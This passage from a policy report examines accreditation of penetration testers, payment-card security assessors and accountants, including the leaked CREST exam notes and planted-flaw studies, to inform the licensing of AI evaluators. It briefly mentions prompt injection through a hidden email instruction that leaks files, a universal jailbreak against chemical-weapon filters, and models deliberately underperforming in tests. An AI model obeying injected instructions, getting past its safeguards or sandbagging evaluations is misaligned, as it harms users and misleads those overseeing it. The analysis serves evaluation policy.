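The best independent account of how the schemes work in practice is a Lancaster University study, *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), by Knowles, Baron and McGarr. It draws on interviews with 54 people: 32 from testing firms, 15 clients, and officials of bodies such as CREST and GCHQ's security arm. Eighteen of the testers worked for CREST members and ten for CHECK firms.

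Most of those interviewed thought CREST and CHECK had done a great deal of good by making individual testers more skilled and firms more professional. They also considered Britain ahead of the rest of the world. Approval by the schemes had also led many firms to adopt formal systems for protecting data and managing quality.

The same people harshly criticised the reports. Testers were happy with their own but mostly disapproved of other testers'. Clients' opinions ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious", and one said that a report was often little more than the output of Nessus, a scanning program, saved as a PDF. Large clients, who tended to have more technical staff, saw the most variation in quality. The smallest clients, who were least able to judge the work, were the most satisfied, as one would expect with a credence good.

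Clients often could not tell testing firms apart, even when the firms had CREST or CHECK status. One client said that choosing a tester almost required already being an expert. This was partly because firms meant different things by "penetration test". Some exploited the flaws they found to see how far an attacker could get, while others by default only theorised about what an attacker could do.

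Knowles and colleagues concluded that the schemes had defined testers' technical abilities well and had made a start on firms' internal processes. Neither scheme certified the quality of individual jobs. Both required firms to have a written testing method and reviewed it before admitting them, but when asked which method they followed, one tester answered "Whatever's available". Officials reviewed CHECK reports for quality, but nobody audited CREST reports, and two testers thought CREST should start auditing them.

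Some of the poor quality was in the sellers' interest, so an exam for testers would not affect it. Clients wanted the exact commands to reproduce a flaw so they could check their repairs. Testers rarely supplied them, and one called this a "business decision", since a client who cannot repeat the test has to pay for another.

Several clients who needed CHECK tests said that other organisations deliberately narrowed the scope of theirs because the scheme penalised them for whatever the testers found, and two CHECK firms had heard the same. Even a skilled and honest tester can do little about a weak server that the client has left out of the scope. The risk is greater with an AI developer that must pass an outside evaluation before releasing a model, because the developer has more to lose from a bad result and knows better than anyone where the model is weak.

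These findings are opinions gathered about a decade ago, and testers have a motive to criticise their competitors. McGarr worked for the British Standards Institution, which writes standards, and the paper recommended new ones. But buyers complained as well as sellers, and the paper was favourable to the existing schemes, so bias probably does not explain much of the criticism.

Nobody appears to have measured whether accredited penetration testers find more flaws than unaccredited ones. Knowles and colleagues found no empirical study of how effective penetration testing was in practice, with or without accreditation. The comparison would not be hard to make. Researchers could build a network with 50 known flaws, hire ten accredited firms and ten unaccredited ones to test identical copies without telling them it was an experiment, and count the flaws each firm reported. The case that CREST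 and CHECK improve detection rests on exam results and the opinions of people in the trade.

### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020, documents about CREST's exams appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a large security firm based in Manchester. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* relayed reports that some were in a folder marked "cheatsheets" and gave step-by-step guidance to the exams. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". Multiple-choice questions with their answers also appeared on GitHub.

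NCC Group said the files mixed its old training material with content from elsewhere. CREST replied that the small amount of exam material was out of date and no longer in use. But it suspended its practical exams, revised the material and ordered an investigation.

NCC Group was a founding member of CREST, and one of its directors, Mark Turner, chaired CREST's British arm. Turner took no part in the investigation and later retired as chair by rotation. CREST appointed an investigator who, according to Glover, had no earlier connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The NCSC was also involved. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of which contained worrying content.

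In August 2021, a year after the leak, CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning that an employer answers for what its staff do at work even if it did not know. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) notes that nobody established who had posted the files.

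CREST decided that the case did not meet the threshold for expulsion, and imposed new security and process requirements on the firm. It published a statement of its findings but kept the investigator's report confidential. *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (Pwnie Awards, 2021), a page from a satirical prize for the security industry, mocked the explanation that the report could not be published because of how investigators had collected the evidence.

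NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements but stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the firm knew of or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. CREST likewise saw no anomalies suggesting that candidates had benefited. These findings are less reassuring than they sound, because the investigators were looking back at least six years. Whoever wrote the notes evidently thought they would be useful, but a strong firm's candidates would mostly pass anyway, so a few who passed because of the notes would barely change the firm's results.

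Exam cheating also happens outside security testing, and large audit firms have paid fines for it. The risk is particularly high when an exam reuses practical tasks and one employer sends many candidates, because each candidate can help the next. The same risk would arise if a few large evaluation firms sent their staff to take the same AI exam.

Nothing made public shows that NCC Group influenced the outcome. An investigator gathered the facts, then a panel from CREST's executive, which is elected by CREST's member firms, examined the report and made the recommendations. Glover described the panel as NCC Group's industry peers and offered this as evidence of fairness. It partly supports his claim, since competitors have no wish to shield a rival. But they may also have sent their own staff to the same exams with notes from colleagues, and a harsh precedent could later apply to them. Without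 the investigator's report, outsiders cannot tell whether the penalty was lenient.

CREST protects membership applications better than it protected this decision. It says that only a few of its staff see an applicant's file, and that no council members or assessors do, so a firm's rivals cannot use the process to keep it out. A body for AI evaluators could apply the same rule to discipline by leaving the penalty to people who neither work for a member firm nor owe their seats to one. It could also commit in advance to publishing the findings, with witnesses' names removed.

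### CREST moves into AI

In July 2026 CREST opened an accreditation for firms that use AI in their penetration tests. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reported that more than 50 members had started the process. By September ten firms had passed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026). NCC Group, a founding signatory of CREST's charter on responsible AI, was not among them.

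A second accreditation, which opened in August, is closer to the work of AI evaluators because it is for firms that test the security of clients' AI systems. *Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that assessors look at a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence. The firms' tests cover the whole system around a model, including its data sources, its memory and the tools it can operate. A typical job might be to check whether a hidden instruction in an email can make a company's AI assistant leak files.

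That is a different task from finding out whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. Buyers may not notice the difference. An applicant must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This makes sense for security firms, but an organisation like METR would have to qualify in penetration testing, which it does not practise. If governments adopted this certificate as proof of competence in AI testing generally, they would favour established security firms over the specialists who now do most of the testing of frontier models.

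CREST wrote the new standards with its own AI working group, after members said their clients were asking about AI. It has told the first applicants that they will have a chance to shape what follows. Rottenberg would have expected these firms to make entry harder for later applicants.

### Paying for results instead

Bug bounties don't require credentials. An organisation invites people to look for flaws in its systems and pays the first person to report each genuine one. It doesn't need to know whether the finder passed an exam, because it can check the report by repeating the attack.

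In 2016 the US Department of Defense ran Hack the Pentagon, a programme that paid people to find flaws in several of its public websites. It lasted just under four weeks. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 of them sent in at least one report. The department accepted 138 flaws as genuine, new and eligible for payment. The programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,090 for each accepted flaw, and about half of the money went to the finders. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said a conventional audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million.

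Carter compared only prices. No firm tested the same websites at the same time, so nobody knows how many of the 138 flaws a firm would have found, or what it would have found that the crowd missed. The cost was low partly because around four in five of those who registered reported nothing and earned nothing. Public websites are also the easiest kind of system to open to strangers.

Bounties depend on reports being easy to check, and AI has made checking more work by making plausible reports almost effortless to write. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that a vast number of devices use. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI-written rubbish, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. If three people spend half an hour each on every report, they work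 a combined 30 hours for each real flaw. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

One defence is to accept reports only from people with a record of good ones. This is also a form of accreditation, but people earn it by finding flaws, so it directly measures how well they do so, which an exam can only predict. Newcomers have no record, so the organiser has to provide another way to admit them.

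AI developers have run similar contests. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat filters designed to stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four passed all eight levels of forbidden questions, and one of them did so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

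In an earlier contest, 183 people had failed over two months to find a universal jailbreak against a prototype of the filters. The two results do not conflict, because the prototype was more restrictive and also refused many harmless requests. But a company that had advertised the earlier result as proof that its filters were secure would have misled customers about the version it later opened to the public.

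The contests suggest where a credential matters and where it adds little:

| Kind of test | What the tester hands over | Can others judge it by the result alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a website or network | Steps that someone else can repeat | Yes |
| Defeating a model's safeguards | The prompts and the model's answers | Mostly, though an expert may have to decide whether the answers are dangerous |
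| Finding faults that the organiser planted | A list of faults | Yes, because the organiser has the answers |
| Measuring an ability, such as METR's time horizon | An estimate | No, because it depends on the set-up and the scoring |
| Reporting that a model has no serious problem | A report of what the tester tried | No, because a careless tester would report the same |

A developer or government could buy the work in the first two rows from anyone, and requiring a licence would only reduce the number of people doing it. The last two rows describe much of what METR and other frontier evaluators do. Readers of that work have to rely on the tester's skill and honesty, so a credential could be useful if it predicted both.

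Testers' access to sensitive systems is a separate reason to vet them. A developer cannot offer the public a prize for testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, because a participant could use the model to do harm. CHECK's security clearances address that risk, and they would be justified even if cleared testers found no more flaws than anyone else.

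## Payment card security assessors

Researchers have tested firms that check the security of online shops, including some that an official body had approved, by planting known flaws and counting how many the firms found. Nobody has tested CREST's members this way.

Shops that accept cards handle numbers that thieves can sell. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council to maintain a single set of security rules, the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for everyone who handles those numbers. A shop needs an account with a bank that collects its card payments, and to keep the account it has to show the bank that it meets the standard. American federal law does not require compliance.

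*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how shops that take card payments get their security certified. Every shop must answer a questionnaire about its own security and pass regular scans by an approved scanning vendor, a firm whose software probes the shop's website from outside. Shops that take more than six million card payments a year, and some that take more than one million, must also have a qualified security assessor inspect their systems on site and interview staff. For most shops, the scan is the only outside check. The longest questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31.

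A shop chooses and pays its own assessor and scanning vendor. An unlisted firm can legally offer the same services, but the council does not recognise its work, so being on the council's list is close to having a licence.

### How assessors get on the list and come off it

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) covers both the firm and its staff. A firm needs insurance, two client references and experience equal to either one year of security audits or three separate audits. Each assessor needs a year's experience in each of three security fields and two auditing fields, but can gain experience in all five at the same time. Assessors also need one professional certificate in security and another in auditing. By comparison, CREST's top level called for an estimated 10,000 hours of experience.

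Assessors train and sit an exam every year. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) Qualification* page, newcomers first take a five-hour course and exam on the basics, then a more detailed course and exam in person. Passing these exams shows that someone knows the standard, but not necessarily that they would notice a badly configured server.

The rules on independence deal mostly with ownership and sales. An assessor may not examine a company it controls or has invested in. It may examine a client that uses the assessor's security products if it discloses this in the report, and if it recommends one of those products, it must also mention alternatives. The rules don't change the practice of clients paying their assessors. Negative feedback from clients may affect whether the council renews an assessor's approval. This could expose careless assessors,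 but it also gives a shop that has failed its assessment a way to hurt the assessor.

The council can audit an assessor at any time. Its staff read the firm's reports and the evidence behind them, such as screenshots, configuration files and interview notes, which the firm has to keep for three years. The NCSC's standard for CHECK requires only the report. The extra evidence should help the council catch an assessor who marked a requirement as met without checking it, though it won't reveal a server the assessor never examined.

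A firm that falls short may be offered remediation. It signs an agreement, pays a fee and appears in red on the public list until the council is satisfied, but it can usually keep working. A firm that refuses remediation loses its approval. Buyers can see the red listing, unlike CHECK's private scores, but not the reason for it, and the council refers questions to the firm. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists possible causes, including missing documentation in a series of reports, a weak internal quality programme and lapsed insurance. A buyer would care much more about the first two than the third.

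The council sometimes removes assessors. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that the council revoked the approval of a firm called CSO in August 2011, after CSO failed to correct its deficiencies to the council's satisfaction. Under the 2021 rules, a firm removed for poor quality must wait two years before reapplying.

Scanning vendors face a more practical test. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017), an independent laboratory tests each vendor's scanning tool before the council lists it. The laboratory uses a system with known weaknesses, and researchers could build similar proficiency tests for AI evaluators. Vendors must requalify every year.

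### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop from a popular open-source program and planted 35 flaws in it. Six concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which no outside scan can detect. A scan could in principle find the other 29, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

The researchers then used six scanning services as an ordinary customer would. Four of the vendors were on the council's list and two were not. After each first scan, the researchers repaired only what the vendor insisted on and had the shop scanned again. Once it passed, they counted the flaws that remained.

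| Scanner | On the council's list? | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Found, but no repair required | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 7 | 20 |
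| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 4 | 25 |

All six scanners passed a shop that still had serious flaws. The columns do not quite add up because repairing one flaw sometimes removed another. Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's equipment. Scanner 1 charged six times as much as Scanner 4 for the same scan, and its customers had no easy way to know this.

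In some cases, the scanners failed to detect the flaws at all. The researchers had left both login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them. None of the vendors' scanners found either flaw, although SQL injection is one of the first things a human penetration tester tries. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanner, many of them aimed at this type of flaw. Of four general-purpose website scanners, one found one of the two injection flaws and the others found neither. Automated scanning from outside seems to be a weak method for finding this type of flaw, so stricter vetting of the vendors would not have helped much.

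Some scanners also misjudged problems they had detected. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. This is an automatic fail under the council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 insisted on a repair. The other four mentioned it as a minor point and passed the shop. The shop's owner could read about the problem in the report, but a bank that looked only at the result would see a pass.

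DeAngelo's formula separates the two problems, if a demand for repair counts as reporting. Scanner 1 found 17 of the 29 flaws (59%) and demanded repairs for 10 of those 17 (also 59%). The product of the two rates is 34%. Demanding repairs for everything it found would have raised that figure to 59% with no improvement in its technology. This slightly overstates the fault, since the rules allow a shop to keep two of the seven flaws it let through. Scanner 2 demanded repairs for every flaw it found, so its figure was 72%, the same as its detection rate.

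Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning vendor might earn more, because customers get frustrated when they fail a scan. Their data fit that explanation, but also fit a vendor having set its severity ratings badly. Scanner 2 was both strict and expensive, so strictness evidently does not drive every customer away.

The comparison between approved and unapproved vendors is close to the kind of evidence missing from the British schemes, but it is too small to be conclusive. The worst scanner was unapproved, but the other unapproved scanner found as many flaws as Scanner 5, which was approved. The researchers declined to conclude that approved scanners were better. They also chose vendors that looked reputable and were fairly affordable, so a random sample of the council's list might have done worse.

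The approved vendors had all passed the council's laboratory test. Perhaps the flaws planted in the test were easier to find, or the vendors had learned what to expect. The council told the researchers that it was constantly changing the test to try to stop vendors from gaming it. It also said that its laboratories leave out flaws with a severity score below 4 out of 10, but this does not explain the missed injection flaws, which score 9.8.

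### Real shops, and shops with a seal

The researchers also checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using 17 tests light enough not to disturb them. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan. The researchers could not see the sites' scan results but assumed that most had passed, because the sites' banks required it, though some banks may not have been checking. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of the sites, was running a script from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. More alarming flaws were rarer, with an open database on 59 sites and an unencrypted connection for sensitive data on 169.

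An earlier experiment tested security seals, a similar service outside the council's scheme. A shop displays a seal to show that a security company has scanned its website and found no problems. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues built a shop with 12 planted flaws and had eight seal providers scan it. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws it claimed to look for. Five others found three or four each, and two found none. Those two had only listed the site's open connections and looked for certain known files, partly with Nessus, the scanning program whose raw output annoyed the British clients. Three ordinary website scanners found five or six flaws each, at least as many as the best seal provider.

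The researchers then asked 1,000 shops that displayed a seal for permission to attack them by hand. Nine agreed. The researchers spent no more than one working day on each and found serious flaws in seven. They could order goods at whatever price they liked at three of the four web shops they checked for this flaw. When they wrote to another certified shop to ask for permission, the apostrophe in a word such as "don't" caused a database error, a classic symptom of SQL injection. The nine volunteers are not a representative sample, though shops that doubted their own security would presumably have been less willing to take part.

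Seal providers also reported failed scans poorly. When a shop failed a scan and did not fix the problem in time, most providers made the seal invisible, so customers could not tell a shop that had failed from one that had never bought a seal. Norton's seal stayed up even after a scan had found flaws. Attackers could learn more than customers by running a program that visited the sites every day and recorded which seals had disappeared. Over two months, the researchers saw seals vanish or reappear on 333 sites.

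No accreditation body backed the seals, and their providers found a smaller share of planted flaws than the council's approved vendors did five years later. The council should not be credited with the difference, because the seal experiment concentrated on flaws in the shop's own software, and the approved vendors also did very badly on flaws of that kind. Three of the four vendors found none of the eight that Rahaman and colleagues planted, and Scanner 2 found two.

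### Breaches at CardSystems and Target

Neither experiment tested the assessors who visit large companies. Rahaman and colleagues could not have tested them without a company's cooperation. The public evidence about assessors comes mainly from thefts at companies they had approved. This sample is biased because it leaves out companies where an assessor prevented a break-in.

CardSystems Solutions processed card payments for American shops. In June 2004 Savvis, an internet hosting company that also did security assessments, reported that CardSystems met Visa's security rules, a forerunner of PCI DSS. About three months later, hackers used SQL injection to plant a program that collected card data from the company's network. They exposed some 40 million card accounts and took the details of about 263,000. CardSystems had been keeping data from the cards' magnetic stripes, which the rules required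 it to delete once a payment had gone through.

CardSystems suffered far more than its assessor, Savvis. Visa and American Express said they would stop doing business with CardSystems, and another company bought it before the end of 2005. Savvis carried on until Merrick Bank sued it in 2008. Merrick handled card payments for shops that used CardSystems, and said the theft had cost it about $16 million. The bank argued that CardSystems had been storing the forbidden data for years and that a careful assessor would have noticed.

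CardSystems, not Merrick, had hired Savvis, so the bank had to persuade a court that an assessor owes a duty of care to outsiders who rely on its report. The case does not seem to have produced a final judgment that Savvis owed such a duty or had broken it.

At Target, the American retail chain, the theft came even sooner after the assessment. Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013. That November, thieves used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into its network and put software on its tills that copied the details of about 40 million customers' cards. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices inside Target's network, which an outside scan would not have shown.

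Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, the security firm they said had assessed Target. They alleged Trustwave had scanned Target's network that September and found no weaknesses. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to the firm. The banks withdrew the suit within about a week, so no court decided whether Trustwave had been careless or owed them anything. Target later paid banks and card companies tens of millions of dollars. Target's assessment was never made public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessor missed the weakness, left it out of the report or was never asked to look at that part of the network.

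After breaches like these, the council usually replies that an assessment describes a company on one date, and that the company's security may have lapsed afterwards. Visa went further in 2009, saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Some companies' security does lapse after an assessment, since one new server or missed update can make a compliant company noncompliant. But a later lapse cannot explain the CardSystems case if Merrick was right that the forbidden data had been there for years, or the results of the planted-flaw experiment, in which the flaws were present during the scans.

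Visa's claim is weaker than it sounds. Investigators who examine a company after a theft know where to look, and the standard has so many detailed requirements that they will nearly always find one the company had broken. If every breached company is found to have been non-compliant, a breach can be evidence against the assessor who said the company was compliant, but never against the standard.

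The PCI Security Standards Council has tried to make compliance reflect more than a company's security at the time of assessment. Its *Updates Made to Qualified Security Assessor Program* (2023) required assessors to complete a worksheet of "items noted for improvement", intended to support security as a continuous process. Assessors had until October 2023 to start using the worksheet, and the council discontinued it the following March. A more lasting change required more small online shops to buy scans, because the council said breaches were hitting such shops "at alarming rates". This change did not improve the quality of the scans.

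Every assessor signs a contract promising to cover the costs if a third party sues the council or its member card companies over the assessor's negligence, and the contract requires insurance to back this promise. A bank that loses money because of a bad report gets no such promise. It has to sue, as Merrick did, and may not win. If outsiders could recover their losses from careless assessors, insurers would have a reason to check assessors' work. A law that licensed AI evaluators would also have to settle whether outsiders can recover their losses, because the people harmed by a missed fault will rarely be the evaluator's clients.

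### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In December 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a case against the hotel group Wyndham over its data security. According to a legal commentary by Francis and a co-author, the settlement required Wyndham to comply with PCI DSS and have an independent audit every year. The FTC was now relying on these audits itself, and three months later it set out to learn how assessors carried them out.

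In March 2016 the FTC (2016) ordered nine firms to explain how they assessed their clients. The firms ranged from small specialists to PricewaterhouseCoopers, Verizon and Mandiant. They could not refuse, and had 45 days to answer.

Many of the FTC's questions concerned money and the client's influence. The FTC asked how assessors bid for work and staffed it, according to Data Protection Report (2016), a law firm's blog. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the FTC also asked how many assessments each firm did a year and how much revenue they brought in, and demanded copies of at least two assessments from 2015. Other questions covered how assessors and clients dealt with each other and what else the firms sold, such as investigations after a breach (Robinson+Cole, a law firm, in *FTC issues 9 orders for PCI DSS compliance assessment information*). Firms also had to describe how they handled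 conflicts between assessing clients and advising them, according to Veltsos (2016), writing for an IBM security blog.

The FTC also asked each firm what percentage of its clients it had found compliant. The answer would be hard to interpret by itself, because a firm that passed 99% of its clients might be lenient, or it might find plenty of problems and wait for clients to fix them before writing the final report. Comparing early drafts with final reports would help tell these apart. A better check would be to send a second assessor, whom the client had not chosen, to some of the same companies. Researchers had already done something similar with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

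More than ten years later, the FTC does not appear to have published a study based on the answers. It had the legal power to collect pass rates, revenues and the reports themselves, which no academic researcher could have obtained. Without that information, the public knows a fair amount about how well automated scanners find flaws, but very little about what human assessors find or how much of it they leave out of their reports.

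## The accountant's licence and the 150-hour rule

The PCI council can only keep an unapproved assessor off its list. American states go further with accountants and forbid anyone without a licence from signing an audit. From 1983 onwards, states also made that licence harder to get, at different times, so researchers can check whether the stricter requirement produced better accountants.

### What the licence requires and reserves

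A certified public accountant (CPA) holds a licence from a state board of accountancy. Candidates in every state sit the same four-part exam, set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's membership body. They also need a degree and some experience. Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed* (2026) lists the usual combinations:

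- a graduate degree in accounting and one year of work
- a bachelor's degree in accounting, 30 more credit hours of study and one year of work
- a bachelor's degree in accounting and two years of work, a route that most states have added since 2025

A bachelor's degree normally takes four years and 120 credit hours, so the extra 30 hours amount to about a fifth year at college.

Only licensed accountants may do what the law calls "attest" work, in which an accountant examines a client's accounts or claims and vouches for them to others. New York law defines this to include any audit under generally accepted auditing standards, or under similar standards from a federal agency or a recognised accountancy body (quoted by the New York State Education Department, 2026). The accountant must be independent of the client. In Texas, attest work must also be done through a licensed firm, according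 to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, but a CPA can do bookkeeping and tax work through an unlicensed firm if the firm's written material warns that the board does not regulate the service.

### Thirty more hours

In the 1980s Congress held hearings on why several American companies had collapsed soon after auditors approved their accounts. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) describes how the threat of federal regulation led the AICPA to reform itself. In 1988, 84% of its voting members agreed to require 150 credit hours of new members from 2000. Florida had already made the rule part of its licensing requirements, and every other state eventually followed. Existing CPAs were exempt, so the members had voted for a requirement that only newcomers would have to meet, much as Rottenberg would have predicted.

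The AICPA said the rule would improve the quality of CPAs' work. But most states did not require any of the extra hours to be in accounting or business, and the AICPA itself favoured more liberal arts and general business courses. In Oklahoma, a bill that required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it. It passed once the wording allowed other advanced courses.

Supporters and critics of licensing both expect such a rule to reduce the number of entrants. Supporters also expect those who still enter to be better, because they know more or because only committed people will put up with the extra year. Friedman's followers expect no improvement. Quality might even fall, since the most able candidates give up the most pay by spending another year at college.

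### Fewer candidates, strong ones included

Barrios obtained figures from the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) on first-time exam candidates between 1984 and 2004, by university. Barrios compared the change in candidate numbers in states that adopted the rule with the change over the same years in states that had not yet adopted it. Suppose candidate numbers fall from 100 to 90 in a state with the rule and rise from 100 to 106 in a state without it. The first state then has about 15% fewer candidates than if it had followed the second state's trend.

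The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15%. The number who passed all four parts in one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. Numbers had risen by 21% in the year before the rule took effect, as people hurried to avoid it, so some of the later drop may be people who had sat the exam early. However, numbers stayed low for at least three years.

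At the average university, the number of candidates who passed every part of the exam fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting. The share who did so, averaged across universities, rose from 16% to 17%, because the number of weaker candidates fell even faster. A state board that watched only its pass rate would therefore have missed the loss of strong candidates. Barrios argues that losing weak candidates does little for the profession, since the exam would have kept them out anyway. This argument is slightly too strong, because people who fail can try again.

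Sutherland and colleagues (2023) found in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* that the rule reduced entry into accounting 13% more among minority candidates than among others. Their analysis of parents' income and financial aid suggests that the cost of the extra year explains the difference.

### Careers after the exam

To find out whether the remaining entrants were better, Barrios collected LinkedIn profiles of CPAs in 11 states, with a final sample of 17,592 people. Those under the rule had graduated 14 years later than the others on average, so a simple comparison would have confused the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Barrios therefore matched people of the same gender who had started work in the same year. Accountants under the rule had seemed to win promotion sooner, but that advantage disappeared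 after matching.

| What Barrios compared | Result for accountants under the rule | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to promotion | No significant difference | Firms may promote people for pleasing clients |
| Time to becoming a partner | No significant difference | It leaves out everyone who never became one |
| Time with each employer | No significant difference | Good accountants may leave for better jobs |
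| Time in public accounting | Between 71 days less and 217 days more | Staying in the field is not the same as doing it well |
| Writing in online job descriptions | Slightly shorter, equally complex | A job description is nothing like an audit report |

The data were good enough to show some differences, such as faster promotion for CPAs with a master's degree than for those without one. But Barrios had planned the sample to detect changes of roughly 10% to 25%, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement.

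A more serious weakness is that none of these measures counts the errors an accountant found or missed. In DeAngelo's terms, fast promotion might indicate skill at detecting errors, but it is little evidence of reporting them, and an auditor who keeps upsetting clients may well wait longer for promotion. Barrios had a fair reason for not using audit results as the main measure, since they also depend on the client's managers and the threat of lawsuits. Barrios also shows that the career measures correlate with better audits at the state level, though this is weak evidence about individuals. 55% of the people in the sample had left public accounting, so much of their later career had nothing to do with auditing.

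The results also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* found that accountants under the rule were more likely to work for one of the four largest firms, earned more and left public accounting sooner. It too found that they were promoted no faster. By 2021 the paper no longer found a difference in departures, and Barrios described data on CPAs' wages as unavailable. Higher pay would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a shortage of accountants raises wages even if nobody becomes more skilled. The journal version, Barrios (2022), still found no difference in quality. No other researcher appears to have shown that the rule improved accountants' work. Barrios cites Clikeman, Schwartz and Lathan's survey of 400 candidates, which found that the rule had no effect on the candidates' ethical views or their commitment to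 the profession.

This evidence is about tightening a requirement within an existing licence. Everyone in Barrios's LinkedIn sample was a CPA who had passed the national exam and answered to a state board. The first 120 hours, the exam or the risk of losing the licence may matter a lot even if the last 30 hours do not. Only a comparison with unlicensed auditors could show what would happen without a licence, and there are almost none to study because the law generally requires auditors to have one.

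### Why states loosened the rule

In January 2025 Ohio became the first state to enact one of the new routes, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule* (2026) reported that by spring 2026, 38 states had changed their laws or board rules and ten more were working on changes. Florida, where the 150-hour rule began in 1983, ended its 2026 legislative session without passing a bill.

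Most of these states have kept the 150-hour route and added another. *Maryland Expands CPA Licensure Pathways in Push to Address Talent Shortage* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) describes a Maryland law that lets candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work from October 2026. Either way the licence takes about six years, but candidates on the new route earn a salary in the fifth year.

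The main reason for the change was a shortage of accountants, and another was cost. Paul Knopp, the head of KPMG in the United States, said that "the cost of becoming a CPA has become too high" (Zank, 2025). The old argument for the rule was that more study makes better and more committed accountants. The AICPA and NASBA had long supported the rule, but they softened their position once states began to act, according to CFO Brew's *The rise and fall of the 150-hour rule* (2025). They then proposed their own new route to a licence for the model law that states copy. An AICPA official said the state efforts had shown the need for a "unified approach". Uniform rules matter to CPAs who work in several states, since each state decides whether to recognise a licence from another.

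Friedman and Rottenberg expected the members of a trade to keep tightening its entry requirements, but they did not account for large firms that employ the trade's newcomers. KPMG, for example, needs a steady supply of recruits, and a shortage probably hurts it more than extra competition would.

It is too early to know whether accountants who skip the fifth year do worse work. States have again changed their rules at different times, so researchers could repeat Barrios's comparison in reverse, this time using audit inspection results to measure quality.

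### SOC 2 reports

Accountants' reserved work now extends well beyond accounts. In a System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) report, a CPA gives an opinion on how a company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. Business customers often demand this report before they sign a contract. SOC reports date from 2011, and CPAs prepare them under the AICPA's attestation standards, so a security specialist without a CPA licence cannot sign one. The accountants' own institute in effect extended their licence into computer security by writing those standards.

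Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect the evidence for these reports. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, CPAs complain that some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not CPA firms, so some pass their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small, that do the examination and sign the report. One critic described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. The critics compete with these firms, and the AICPA owns the magazine, so both have an interest. The vendors reply that their tools make the reports cheaper and easier to get.

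In March 2026 an anonymous post on Substack accused one vendor, the start-up Delve, of producing identical audit reports, inventing evidence of security controls and using unaccredited firms overseas. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve disputes the claims and says the reports are similar because the industry uses standard templates. Several of Delve's clients announced that they were moving to rivals, perhaps only because the publicity worried them. No official body has published a finding against Delve. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services that it does not name.

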